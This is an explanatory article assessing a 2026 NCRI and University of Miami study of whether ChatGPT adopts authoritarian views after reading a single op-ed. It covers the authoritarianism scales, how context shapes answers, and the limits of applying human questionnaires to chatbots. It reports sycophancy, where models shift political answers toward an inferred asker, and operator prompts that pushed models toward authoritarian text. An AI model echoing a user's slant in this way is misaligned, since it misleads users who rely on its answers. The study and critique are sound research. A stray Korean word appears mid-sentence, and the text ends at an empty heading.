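# The NCRI and University of Miami study of ChatGPT and authoritarian views

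## Who ran the study, and what does "authoritarian" mean in it?

On January 22, 2026, the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), an American nonprofit, and the University of Miami released a study of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The researchers reported that two of the models behind it, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, quickly took on left- or right-wing authoritarian leanings after a user shared a short text or a single op-ed.

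ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Nobody can determine its politics by inspecting the program, but researchers can give it political statements and record how far its answers agree with them. "Leanings" here is shorthand for that level of agreement. Psychologists wrote such questionnaires to measure authoritarianism in people, so the results depend a good deal on what the questionnaires count as authoritarian and on what text the model was given when it answered. NCRI's track record is also relevant, because it helped run the study.

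### The institute

Joel Finkelstein, a neuroscientist who had studied cocaine addiction in mice at Princeton, and Adam Sohn, a former Wall Street trader, founded NCRI in May 2018. They had met on a plane a few months before. Blackman (2025) reports in *Where Hate Hides*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, that Sohn saw racist and antisemitic word clouds on Finkelstein's laptop and wanted to find out whether he was sitting next to a terrorist. Sohn became chief executive and Finkelstein chief scientist. They collected posts in bulk from sites such as Gab and 4chan, tracked which slurs, memes and code words were spreading, and warned when the spread looked likely to end in violence.

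The institute became known through its early reports. Shearn (2021), in *How these researchers track viral outbreaks of online hate that lead to violence*, recounts how NCRI described a surge of antisemitism on fringe sites two weeks before a Gab user murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. In December 2020, weeks before the attack on the US Capitol, it published a report on the QAnon conspiracy movement. It has since covered Nigerian sextortion rings, Qatari money at universities, Chinese influence on TikTok, diversity training, and online support for the man charged with killing a health insurance executive. Chatbots are a new subject for the institute, but the worry behind the work is an old one. Finkelstein told Blackman that using lasers to manipulate animals' brains in a virtual environment felt a lot like what people do on social media.

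Most of NCRI's output consists of white papers, which it publishes itself without peer review. In 2021 Shearn listed an unusual mix of backers, including the Anti-Defamation League, George Soros' Open Society Foundations and the Charles Koch Foundation. Blackman adds Rutgers University, the investor David Magerman and several anonymous donors. At the end of 2024 Sohn left to run Narravance, a for-profit partner that sells a tool for tracking stock market risk and shares staff and intellectual property with NCRI. Sohn argues that the partnership keeps the institute from depending on a few rich individuals. It also ties the institute to a business that sells warnings about risk. Lucidodata, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, puts NCRI's 2024 revenue at $3.8 million and its expenses at $4.3 million.

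For years the institute's main university tie was to Rutgers, where Finkelstein has an affiliation and NCRI trains student analysts. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, called it "Rutgers University-based". In March 2026, *I don't trust AI's built-in 'safety systems'*, a magazine column about the ChatGPT study (Horder, 2026), placed NCRI at the University of Miami. The joint release presents Miami as a partner in the study, so the university's involvement is not an independent check on it. Horder found the results extremely concerning but called the study small and its conclusions tentative.

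### Earlier work and its critics

The most consequential report by the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), has also drawn the most detailed criticism. NCRI's analysts compared how many posts carried a given hashtag on Instagram and on TikTok. For pop culture and general politics, Instagram had about twice as many posts, roughly in line with its larger number of users. For topics sensitive to the Chinese government, it had more than 10 times as many, and for Tibet about 37 times as many. NCRI saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to China's interests, and congressional leaders cited NCRI's work when they passed the law forcing a sale or ban of the app.

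Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that NCRI had made two basic errors. Its analysts counted every post since each platform began, but Instagram (2010) is much older than TikTok's international version (2017), so any topic people cared about in the early 2010s would have more posts on Instagram. They also ignored users' ages. Instagram's users are older, and older and younger people post about different things. Matzko pointed to two spikes of American interest in Tibet, in 2008 and 2016, before TikTok's international launch. The 2008 spike does not help his argument, since Instagram did not exist then either. His broader criticism still holds, because a ratio of lifetime totals cannot separate suppression from the effects of the platforms' and users' ages. Matzko added that this did not clear TikTok of manipulation.

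The closest NCRI has come to replying is a second study with a different design. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues opened 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, registered them all as 16-year-olds, searched for four sensitive terms and recorded the results. TikTok returned far less material critical of China. In this peer-reviewed paper, the researchers call the 2023 hashtag count "preliminary". Giving every account the same age meets part of Matzko's objection, but the search results still depend on what each platform's users have uploaded over the years. KQED reported that TikTok forcefully denied the claims when NCRI first released the follow-up. Nobody can rerun the original count, because TikTok's owner removed the search tools two weeks after the report came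 out.

A less famous NCRI study is closer in design to the ChatGPT one. In the 2024 study's experiment on race, 423 Rutgers undergraduates read either an essay drawn from the antiracism authors Ibram X. Kendi and Robin DiAngelo or one about corn production. They all then read the same neutral story, in which an admissions officer interviews a student and the university rejects the application. The Washington Times (2024) reported that students who had read the antiracism essay more often concluded that the officer was biased and that the rejection was based on race, and more often wanted the officer suspended or fired. Their warmth toward people of color did not measurably change. Psychologists use the term priming for showing people material first to see whether it changes their later answers. The ChatGPT study used this technique on a chatbot instead of students.

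Kendi called the work "pseudoscience", saying it had no peer review, misrepresented his writing and rested on anchoring bias, the tendency for what people see first to influence their later judgments. The New York Times and Bloomberg both looked at the study and decided not to cover it. The College Fix reports a complaint that the Times asked for peer review at the last moment, after its data reporters had raised no problem with the methods. Lee Jussim, the Rutgers psychologist who helped lead the research, told The Washington Times he had no evidence that politics explained the outlets' decisions.

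The lack of peer review is a weaker objection than it sounds. Jo Lukito, who studies communications at the University of Texas, told Blackman that reviewed papers take years in a field where the data change constantly, and chatbots change faster than social media. But without review, no outside referee checks the design before the headlines appear. Kendi's point about anchoring is a stronger objection. If people read an essay about racism and then answer questions about racism, some of the effect may come from the topic being fresh in their minds rather than from a lasting change in their beliefs. The same doubt applies to a language model, perhaps more strongly, because of how it produces its answers.

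### What a pasted article can and cannot change

When someone sends ChatGPT a message, the software adds it to the end of a longer text containing OpenAI's standing instructions, the earlier messages and replies in the chat, and any article the user has pasted. The model receives all of this text, called the context, and uses it to compute a probability for each possible next word fragment. It selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. An op-ed pasted at the start of a chat is therefore used in calculating every word the model writes afterward.

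Users usually want this, because a model couldn't summarize an article without it. It becomes a problem when the user moves on to another question, such as whether the government should ban a protest, and the op-ed is still in the context. Training teaches a model a good deal about when to speak for a text and when only to discuss it, but nothing in the software stops the op-ed's opinions from influencing the next answer.

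ChatGPT's behavior depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes in advance, and on the context. Pasting an article changes only the context. If the same user opens a new chat with memory off, the article is no longer in the context, and it was never in the context of another person using ChatGPT at the same moment. Horder writes of ChatGPT "radicalizing its own output", and "output" is the accurate word because the model itself doesn't change.

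Information from a chat can persist in two ways. ChatGPT has memory features that, if the user leaves them on, save notes about the user and draw on past conversations. The software places whatever it retrieves into the context of the new chat. Something from last week's op-ed could reappear this way, more likely as a note about the user's interests than as the article itself. OpenAI may also train later models on consumer chats unless the user opts out. That changes the weights, but it requires a new round of training on an enormous amount of other text, so it differs from the quick shift that NCRI reported.

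### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, so GPT-5.2 was six weeks old when the study came out. In October 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company announced that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its previous models, both in "instant" mode, where the model answers at once, and in "thinking" mode, where it works through a problem first. This result and what NCRI found when it tested the model could both be true, because a model may give balanced answers to a question asked on its own and still drift once an op-ed is in its context.

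OpenAI has since replaced both models, most recently with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It would take new tests to find out whether the newer models shift in the same way.

### Right-wing authoritarianism

The older of the two questionnaires goes back to Bob Altemeyer, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, and his book *Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (1981). In 1950 Theodor Adorno and colleagues had tried to measure a fascist-leaning personality with a questionnaire on which agreeing was always the authoritarian answer. This was a bad flaw, since some people will agree with almost anything. Adorno's group had also listed nine traits, and Altemeyer found that only three of them reliably went together in the same people:

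- **Submission:** readiness to obey the authorities that a person sees as established and legitimate.
- **Aggression:** hostility toward people whom those authorities seem to condemn.
- **Conventionalism:** strong attachment to the customs that society and its authorities appear to endorse.

Altemeyer called the combination right-wing authoritarianism, or RWA. "Right-wing" here means siding with the established order, whatever it is, so a devoted Communist in the Soviet Union could score high. In North America, high scorers tend to be conservatives, but many conservatives score low.

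One statement in the version that Altemeyer published in *The Authoritarians* (2006) is that "our country desperately needs a mighty leader" to destroy "the radical new ways and sinfulness that are ruining us". Respondents choose among nine options, scored from 1 point for very strong disagreement to 9 for very strong agreement, a format known as a Likert scale.

Other statements point the opposite way, such as "Our country needs free thinkers who have the courage to defy traditional ways". Agreeing with these is the anti-authoritarian answer, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 10, and a 9 becomes a 1. Twenty statements count toward the total, half of them reversed, and scores range from 20 to 180. Someone who very strongly agrees with all twenty gets 10 × 9 + 10 × 1 = 100, the midpoint. Agreeing with everything therefore produces neither a high nor a low score, which is useful with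 people and may matter even more with a chatbot that tends to agree.

### Left-wing authoritarianism

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the left has an equivalent. For *The Authoritarian Specter* (1996), Altemeyer used a questionnaire about submitting to revolutionary leaders and attacking the establishment on their behalf, and found almost nobody in his Canadian samples who scored high. Psychologists began calling left-wing authoritarianism the Loch Ness monster of their field. In *Finding the Loch Ness Monster*, Lucian Conway and colleagues (2018) rewrote the statements from Altemeyer's right-wing scale so that the authority to obey was a liberal one, and found that American liberals agreed with them much as conservatives agreed with the originals. But a person may endorse such a statement for the liberal part and pay little attention to the authoritarian part.

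Thomas Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, started again from scratch. They wrote a large pool of statements, tried them on six samples totaling 7,258 people and kept the ones that clustered. The result is a scale of 39 statements, also in three parts:

- **Antihierarchical aggression:** wanting to overthrow the people at the top and punish them.
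- **Top-down censorship:** wanting authorities to suppress speech that the respondent finds offensive or dangerous.
- **Anticonventionalism:** contempt for traditional values and for the people who hold them, along with moral certainty about progressive ones.

A sample statement is "The rich should be stripped of their belongings and status". People answer each statement on a scale from 1 to 7. If a statement is reverse-worded, the scorer subtracts the answer from 8. The person's score is the average across all the statements.

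Costello and colleagues found that high scorers on the left and right shared much of their personality and outlook, which they took as evidence of a common authoritarian core. But the left-wing authoritarians were less dogmatic, less rigid in their thinking, and more prone to negative emotion. People with high left-wing scores were also more likely to behave aggressively and take part in political violence, which suggests that the scale measures more than strong progressive opinions.

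Skeptics can still object that none of the three parts of Costello's scale directly measures submission to authority, which is central to Altemeyer's account. Someone who wants to strip the rich of everything might be a potential authoritarian, or might be an angry radical who would obey no one. NCRI's researchers seem to have decided the question before they studied chatbots. In the 2025 TikTok paper, Finkelstein and colleagues write of authoritarianism "of the political right" and of the left, citing Altemeyer for the first and Costello for the second.

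This dispute limits what the ChatGPT study's results can show. The right-wing scale partly measures deference to established authority, while much of the left-wing scale measures hostility to it. The scales also use different statements and, in these versions, different scoring ranges. Rises that look equal on the two scales are therefore different kinds of change, and comparing them cannot show whether ChatGPT moves more easily to the left or to the right.

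## What did the researchers do, and what did they find?

The researchers gave ChatGPT pieces of political writing and tested how it answered a prompt after each one. According to Horder's magazine column about the work, most psychological measures hardly changed. The main exception was that ChatGPT repeated the outlook of extreme political content, and authoritarian content had the strongest effect. Horder also reports that ChatGPT saw more hostility in photographs of neutral faces after reading extreme material than before.

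Horder gives no figures for any of this. He also doesn't say which model took which test, which articles the researchers used, how they worded the questions, how many times they ran each test, or whether ChatGPT read something harmless for comparison. NCRI's own report may include these details. From Horder's outline alone, "took on authoritarian leanings" could mean anything from a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale to a complete reversal.

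### Horder's connection to NCRI

Horder seems to have a connection to the researchers, though in the column he calls them "the team" and doesn't mention one. In an article listed on The Spectator's *Max Horder* page, he writes that the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk had shared "our study on political violence in America". That study asked Americans whether murdering Elon Musk or Donald Trump would be justifiable. Gript, an Irish news site, attributes a report on the same subject, *Assassination Culture*, to NCRI, which based it on a survey of 1,264 US residents.

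Horder therefore probably worked on at least one earlier NCRI report, though his exact role is unclear. His LSE profile, *Dr Max Horder*, describes him as an anthropologist and visiting fellow who studies political myth and polarization, and lists no position at NCRI. He also praised another NCRI study in The Spectator Australia's *Why woke doesn’t work* (2025), writing that it "finally puts evidence on the table".

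Because he is friendly to the institute, his alarm about the ChatGPT results should count for slightly less and his caveats for slightly more. He had little reason to call the institute's study small and its conclusions tentative unless they were.

### What moved and what stayed put

Most of the measures didn't move, which is useful evidence that the changes weren't just the effect of reading any long article. How strong this evidence is depends on what those measures were. Personality questionnaires typically cover traits such as talkativeness and tidiness, and an op-ed about crushing protests gives a chatbot no reason to change those answers. A 더 stringent comparison would use measures that an angry op-ed could plausibly shift, such as trust in strangers or support for ordinary party policies. If support for a tax cut rose as much as support for jailing dissidents, ChatGPT would be following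 the op-ed's politics in general, with no particular tendency toward authoritarianism.

Testing many measures also raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers try 20 unrelated measures and accept any result that chance alone would produce one time in 20, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The usual remedy is to publish the choice of main outcome before collecting the data. NCRI had written about authoritarianism for years, so its researchers probably didn't choose the measure after seeing the results, but Horder mentions no published plan.

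To test his statement that language models seem to "mirror authoritarian content most of all", the researchers would need to check whether ChatGPT adopts views less readily from equally forceful op-eds that are not authoritarian, such as a furious libertarian one. They would also need a common unit to compare shifts on different questionnaires.

Psychologists usually calculate an effect size by dividing the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. This can be very misleading with a chatbot. If ChatGPT's average agreement rises from 2.0 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale, and scores in a group of people have a standard deviation of 1.0, the shift is 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. Scores from repeated runs of one chatbot may vary much less, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1. The same shift is then 3 standard deviations, which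 would be enormous in a study of people. Either way, ChatGPT has moved by 0.3 points and still disagrees with the statements. The raw scores before and after are therefore the most important numbers to look for in NCRI's report.

The wording of the prompt matters just as much. Consider three ways to ask about the same statement:

- Would the author of this article agree that the government should ban the protest?
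- In light of this article, should the government ban the protest?
- On a separate matter, should the government ban the protest?

Agreement is the right answer to the first question if the author wants a ban. It is debatable for the second, because the user has asked ChatGPT to take the article into account. Only a rise in agreement on the third would show that the op-ed's opinions had influenced ChatGPT's answer to a question the user had tried to keep separate. Horder writes that ChatGPT "mimics the narrative back to you", which could describe any of the three.

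### How small is small?

Horder doesn't explain in what way the study was small. It could have used few runs or few texts, and the difference is important.

ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers in different chats. Running each test many times averages this out. But op-eds differ too, and repeating a test with one op-ed reveals nothing about the others. If researchers use T texts and run each of them R times, the variance of the average shift (its standard error squared) is roughly

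(variance between texts) / T + (variance between runs) / (T × R)

More runs of the same op-ed reduce only the error from run-to-run variation. If shifts varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between op-eds and another 0.5 between runs, a thousand runs of a single op-ed would leave a standard error of about 0.50 points for op-eds in general. Splitting the thousand runs across 20 op-eds, with 50 runs each, would reduce the standard error to about 0.11.

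NCRI's main finding is that a single op-ed in a chat can be enough to shift ChatGPT's answers. To show that this holds for op-eds generally, the researchers would have to test many of them, one per chat. A study with two or three on each side could show that those particular articles shifted the answers. That would still be worth knowing, since one reliable example proves that the effect can happen, but it wouldn't show how often users should expect it.

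### The face test

In one test, the researchers showed ChatGPT photographs of people with neutral expressions, and it correctly described them as neutral. The researchers then gave it extreme political content and showed it the same photographs. This time, Horder writes, it attributed "significantly more hostility and aggression" to the faces. He doesn't say how much more, or whether he is using "significantly" in the statistical sense.

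The result is harder to dismiss than a change on a political questionnaire, because an op-ed may contain the answer to a question about protests but not to one about a stranger's face. The op-ed can still affect ChatGPT's answer about the face, since the software turns an uploaded image into numbers that the model processes together with the text in its context.

The test makes sense only if ChatGPT's judgments of faces are reasonably stable. *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Robin Kramer of the University of Lincoln tested this. Kramer used photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection of faces that people have rated. Everyone in the photographs he used faced forward with a neutral expression and wore a gray T-shirt against a white background. The image files aren't publicly available online, so they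 probably weren't in ChatGPT's training data.

Kramer first paired faces that people had rated very high and very low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness, and asked ChatGPT which face had more of the trait. Its answers matched the human ratings for more than 85% of the 360 pairs. They matched less often for dominance and trustworthiness than for attractiveness, particularly when people had seen little difference between the two faces.

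These were easy comparisons. Kramer then had ChatGPT and 63 people rate 40 white faces one at a time for attractiveness, from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of about 0.52 with the human average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their correlation with individual people's ratings averaged about 0.36. When ChatGPT rated the faces a second time, its two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people who repeated the task.

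Kramer tested for racial bias by pairing the highest-rated faces from one racial group with the lowest-rated from another. ChatGPT picked the higher-rated face in 58 of 60 pairs. This rules out a crude preference for one race, but a subtler bias might not show up when the ratings are so far apart.

He also reported a halo effect, in which ChatGPT credited attractive people with other good qualities. In 92.5% of pairs, it chose the more attractive face for at least one of three traits (intelligence, sociability and confidence). That standard is lenient, because choosing at random for each trait separately would meet it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The evidence that ChatGPT's judgments track people's is much stronger than the evidence for the halo effect.

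Kramer didn't ask ChatGPT about hostility or give it an article to read first, so his work neither confirms nor contradicts NCRI's. It does suggest that ChatGPT's face ratings contain real information, and that they vary between attempts even when nothing has changed. Random variation should cancel out over enough faces, but it may not over a handful. It can also produce a false rise in hostility ratings if researchers keep only the faces that ChatGPT called neutral the first time. Some of those faces will have received an unusually low hostility rating by chance, and they will tend to score higher the second time whatever ChatGPT reads in between.

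Another complication is that a face with a neutral expression can still make a good or bad impression. In 13 experiments with four models and nearly 8,000 trials, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji tested whether language models judge people's character from their faces, as humans do without justification. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reliably judged competence and trustworthiness from facial features. It also judged related traits, extended its judgments to the faces of primates, and even linked faces to murder.

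A chatbot can call a person's facial expression neutral and still rate the person as threatening, even without having read an op-ed. If NCRI's researchers asked about the expression before the political content and about hostility afterward, the answers could differ simply because the questions did. The comparison requires asking the same question both times and getting the answer on a numerical scale.

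### NCRI's earlier experiments on people

NCRI had looked for the same effect in humans in *Instructing Animosity* (Jagdeep et al., 2024), a study of antiracism essays. The paper called the effect hostile attribution bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to see hostile intent where the situation gives no sign of any. Its surveys also included questions on authoritarian attitudes, so the two studies share that subject as well as the use of priming.

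In the experiment with the rejected college applicant, students who had read the antiracism essay were compared with students who had read about corn. The first group rated the admissions officer about 21% higher for discrimination, 12% higher for unfairness, 26% higher for harm to the applicant and 35% higher for microaggressions. They were also 16% more willing to demand a public apology. Jagdeep and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,086 college students from around the country and found similar effects.

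The percentages are differences between average scores, so 35% does not mean that 35% more students saw microaggressions. They also depend on how the researchers number the answers. A rise from 2.0 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 35%, but if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the rise would be from 1.0 to 1.7, or 70%. If NCRI reported ChatGPT's shifts as percentages, readers would need the underlying scores to interpret them.

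The researchers did give the underlying scores for an experiment on anti-Islamophobia training. They recruited 2,017 American adults, had them read either training material or the corn essay, and described two men, Ahmed Akhtar and George Green, convicted of identical terrorism charges. Those who read the training material rated Ahmed's trial as less fair, averaging 4.92 against 5.25 in the corn group, a difference of about 6%. The two groups' ratings of George's trial did not differ significantly.

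Including George makes this a better experiment than the one with the college applicant. If the training material had only made people more suspicious in general, they should have doubted both trials. Instead, they seem to have applied what they had read about Muslims to the man with the Muslim name. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks, because Jagdeep and colleagues report a separate test for each man instead of a direct test of whether Ahmed's ratings fell more than George's.

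The applicant experiment had no equivalent of George. One essay said that dealing with white people causes "serious anguish" for people of color, and the other said that America's corn crop was worth over $86 billion in 2021. The essays differ in subject, tone and whether they accuse anyone, so the results can't show which difference made students suspicious of the admissions officer. The Washington Times reported that the study called for further research, and separating these causes would be a good place to start.

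### Politics or unpleasant text?

The face test raises the same question. Extreme political writing is usually full of enemies, threats and violence, so ChatGPT might rate faces as more hostile after reading it because of the politics or simply because the text is nasty. If a crime novel has the same effect, the finding is about how the mood of earlier text affects a chatbot's later answers, and has little to do with authoritarianism.

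Researchers can separate these explanations by varying what ChatGPT reads before it rates the faces:

| What ChatGPT reads before the second rating | What a similar rise in hostility would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it simply sees the faces again | Repeating the question changes the answer |
| A dull article of the same length, such as the corn essay | Any long text changes the answer |
| A violent story with no politics, such as a bar fight | Unpleasant content is enough |
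| A calm op-ed on a minor political question, such as parking rules | Political subjects are enough |
| An authoritarian op-ed in mild, polite language | Authoritarian ideas matter even without the anger |

The bar fight is the most important of these. To make the comparison fair, the researchers could ask people to rate how threatening each text feels and use only texts with similar ratings. Suppose the hostility ratings then rose by 1.0 points after the authoritarian op-ed and by 0.9 after the bar fight. The politics would account for about 0.1 points, but researchers who compared the op-ed only with the corn essay would have attributed nearly all of the 1.0-point rise to politics.

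A counterpart to George Green would also help. The researchers could have ChatGPT rate the faces for something irrelevant, such as age, and rate how threatening pictures of dogs or houses look. If ChatGPT also rated the houses as more threatening after reading the op-ed, the op-ed would have made its answers more negative in general. If only its ratings of the faces changed, and especially if they changed most for a group that the op-ed attacked, the content of the op-ed would be the better explanation.

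A student who has rated a face remembers doing it, so psychologists usually give each text to a different group of people and hope that the groups are alike. ChatGPT has no record of earlier chats if memory is off, so researchers can show it a face in one chat with no article, in another after the op-ed and in a third after the bar fight, and repeat each as often as they like. Horder doesn't say whether NCRI's before-and-after ratings came from separate chats or a single one. In a single chat, ChatGPT's input would have included its earlier answers, and the repeated question might have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

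## Can a questionnaire written for people measure a chatbot's views?

Costello's left-wing questionnaire is useful partly because its scores correlate with how people behave. ChatGPT's score would be similarly useful if it predicted what ChatGPT writes for its users. Even a flawless experiment by NCRI would not show whether it does, because a chatbot that agrees with more of the questionnaire's statements might not give slanted advice about, say, a protest. Several groups have compared chatbots' questionnaire answers with their other writing, but not after pasting an op-ed into the chat.

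### The case for borrowing the tests

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, give the main reasons for using these questionnaires on chatbots. Psychologists based the tests on theories and checked them on people, and researchers can easily give the same statements to any model with software such as *The Ethics Engine* (2025). Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, add that companies train models to be careful, so a model's response to a blunt statement may reveal a tendency that its polished answers hide.

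The scores also contain some information. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Models that scored high on sexism tended to score high on racism too, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. That figure is very uncertain with so few models (the 95% range is roughly 0 to 0.8), but two other correlations were also in the direction psychologists would expect.

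NCRI's design has the advantage of comparing ChatGPT with itself, with and without the op-ed. If ChatGPT tended to pick the last answer in a list, a single score would not reliably measure its political views. But as long as the op-ed didn't change that tendency, it would affect both scores equally, and subtracting one from the other would remove it.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to using human psychological tests on AI models. They call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score as a human trait, because psychological tests are calibrated to a particular population. A score of 120 out of 180 on Altemeyer's scale means something because psychologists know how people with that score differ from people who score 60. Nobody has that information about chatbots. The objection is convincing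 against a headline that says ChatGPT "is" authoritarian. It matters less if researchers treat the score as a summary of what the model wrote, but then they have to show that the score predicts something beyond those answers.

### Answers that change with the form

Jung and colleagues checked how stable the models' answers were. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. When they replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark, most models still gave at least three quarters of the same answers. But when they reversed the options to run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and another, Llama 3.1 8B, repeated 28% on the racism test.

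Einwiller and colleagues ran a similar check on authoritarianism questionnaires and found little effect. Models' overall rates of authoritarian answers in the two orders correlated at 0.93. The two results are compatible because Jung and colleagues counted any change of answer, including one from "agree" to "strongly agree", while Einwiller and colleagues compared averages over many statements, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. An average over a long questionnaire is therefore much more reliable than a single answer, and ChatGPT's reply to one statement is very weak evidence of its views.

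A tendency to agree with everything is a more serious problem for NCRI, since an op-ed could plausibly strengthen it. The reversed statements in Altemeyer's scale would cancel out a general rise in agreement, but a questionnaire with few of them would cancel out much less of it. On a 39-statement scale with four reversed, a one-point rise in agreement with every statement would raise the average by (35 − 4) / 39, or about 0.8 points. The simplest check is to look at the reversed statements separately. If ChatGPT had moved toward authoritarian views, it should agree with them less after the op-ed.

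*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the language of the test, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers each added significant variation to most models' political scores. Giving a test once can therefore be quite unreliable, particularly if the researchers set the model to pick its most probable answer every time. That setting makes the answers look stable, but they remain very sensitive to wording. Repeating one wording a thousand times doesn't show how the model would respond to other wordings, just as repeating one op-ed doesn't show how it would respond to other op-eds.

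*Navigating the digital spectrum* also describes positions that are both authoritarian and left-wing as relatively hard to elicit from models. This may be compatible with NCRI's seemingly conflicting result on the left, because the two use different measures. On a political map, such a position combines left-wing economics with support for strong authority, while much of Costello's scale measures hostility to the people at the top. A model could resist supporting strong authority combined with left-wing economics and still agree with statements hostile to those in power.

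Models also respond to clues about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models on three sets of political questions, and all six leaned left by default. Their answers shifted a lot when the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican and nothing else changed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A pasted op-ed is a decent clue to the user's politics, so a questionnaire score can't show whether ChatGPT is responding to the op-ed itself or to the user's apparent politics. NCRI could have separated the two by having the user say, in some chats, that the op-ed came from a relative whose politics they dislike.

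### Ticking a box and writing a letter

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, points out that people do not typically use a chatbot by making it choose from fixed answers. Jung and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing each model's questionnaire scores with its work on a related task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical to test for racism, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas to test moral values.

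The scores were poor predictors of bias in the tasks. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended, if anything, to show more of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

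Counting words like "warm" is a crude way to detect sexism, and each test had only one task to predict, so the results are better evidence that the scores fail to predict behavior than that they predict the opposite. NCRI's result still needs support from a test closer to ordinary use, such as asking ChatGPT to draft a letter to a city council after it has read the op-ed.

### Four tests of the same thing

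For AuAu, Einwiller and colleagues at the University of Passau did this kind of comparison for authoritarianism itself. They tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States in four ways:

- **Tick-box:** the model rates its agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires.
- **Written comment:** it reflects on the same statements in its own words, and other models judge whether it agreed.
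- **Scenario:** it reads one of 120 short situations and picks one of five responses. In one, looting follows a natural disaster and the mayor proposes mandatory six-month jail sentences.
- **Realistic request:** it answers 1,000 writing requests on political subjects, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia, and a judge model looks for authoritarian views that the answer endorses without enough criticism.

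The estimates are the share of answers that were authoritarian, whether mildly or strongly. In written comments, they ranged from 15% for YandexGPT to 79% for GigaChat, both Russian models. On realistic requests, they ranged from about 1% to 7.7%, and the American model Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest.

The closest of the 17 to the models NCRI tested is GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same family. These are its percentages for the three parts of right-wing authoritarianism, with the first two columns drawn from the five questionnaires that separate the parts:

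| Part | Tick-box | Written comment | Scenario | Realistic request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aggression | 15.2 | 9.6 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Submission | 10.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Conventionalism | 21.5 | 11.0 | 19.1 | 0.0 |

The written-comment figures are very uncertain (the 95% range for aggression is 0% to 49.5%), but the figures in the last column are clearly lower than those in the tick-box column. A model can agree with a fair number of authoritarian statements yet almost never express such views in a policy statement.

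Some of the gap comes from how the tests measure authoritarianism. Many writing requests give a model little chance to be authoritarian, although Einwiller and colleagues found no consistent increase in authoritarian answers when they looked only at requests that seemed likely to provoke them. In the looting scenario, one of the five responses is to punish people harshly for stealing luxuries but leniently for taking food. It is the second-toughest option, so it apparently counts as authoritarian, but many people would call it moderate.

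Some of what the questionnaires count as authoritarian is also odd. One includes a statement about regularly checking, on leaving the apartment, that the stove is off. In people this habit may go with rigid thinking, but it can't apply to ChatGPT. For another questionnaire, on belief in a dangerous world, AuAu's appendix lists no reversed statements, although at least four of the ten say roughly the opposite, including one that ends "we do not live in a dangerous world". If the scoring followed that list, a model that agreed with those four and rejected the rest would get a 40% authoritarian rate for thinking the world is fairly safe. With 15 questionnaires in the average, this would add less than 3 percentage points to its overall rate. That is too little to explain the gap, but it is a reason not to take the exact percentages too seriously.

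Einwiller and colleagues then asked whether models with high rates on one test also had high rates on realistic requests. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.65 for written comments, 0.56 for scenarios and 0.01 for tick-box answers. The last figure suggests that tick-box answers, the usual format for these questionnaires, are a poor guide to how models handle realistic requests. But its 95% range runs from −0.47 to 0.61, so there could still be a fairly useful relationship.

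The correlation also compares different models, showing whether those with higher scores write more authoritarian text. NCRI needs to know whether one model's text changes when its score does. For AuAu, Einwiller and colleagues gathered some evidence on this by repeating the tests with operator instructions (standing text that a company can place ahead of a user's message) written to favor authoritarian views. Authoritarian answers became more common in 15 of the 17 models, and in those 15 the change also appeared in responses to realistic requests. So a shift on a questionnaire can come with a shift in ordinary writing. An op-ed is a much weaker influence than an instruction, though, and the form of the test still mattered, since GPT-5 mini's tick-box answers moved about ten times as far as its written comments on the same statements.

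None of this covers the left-wing half of NCRI's result. AuAu uses Altemeyer's definition of authoritarianism throughout, and its 15 questionnaires don't include Costello's scale, though one of them measures dogmatism on both the left and the right.

### When the judge makes mistakes

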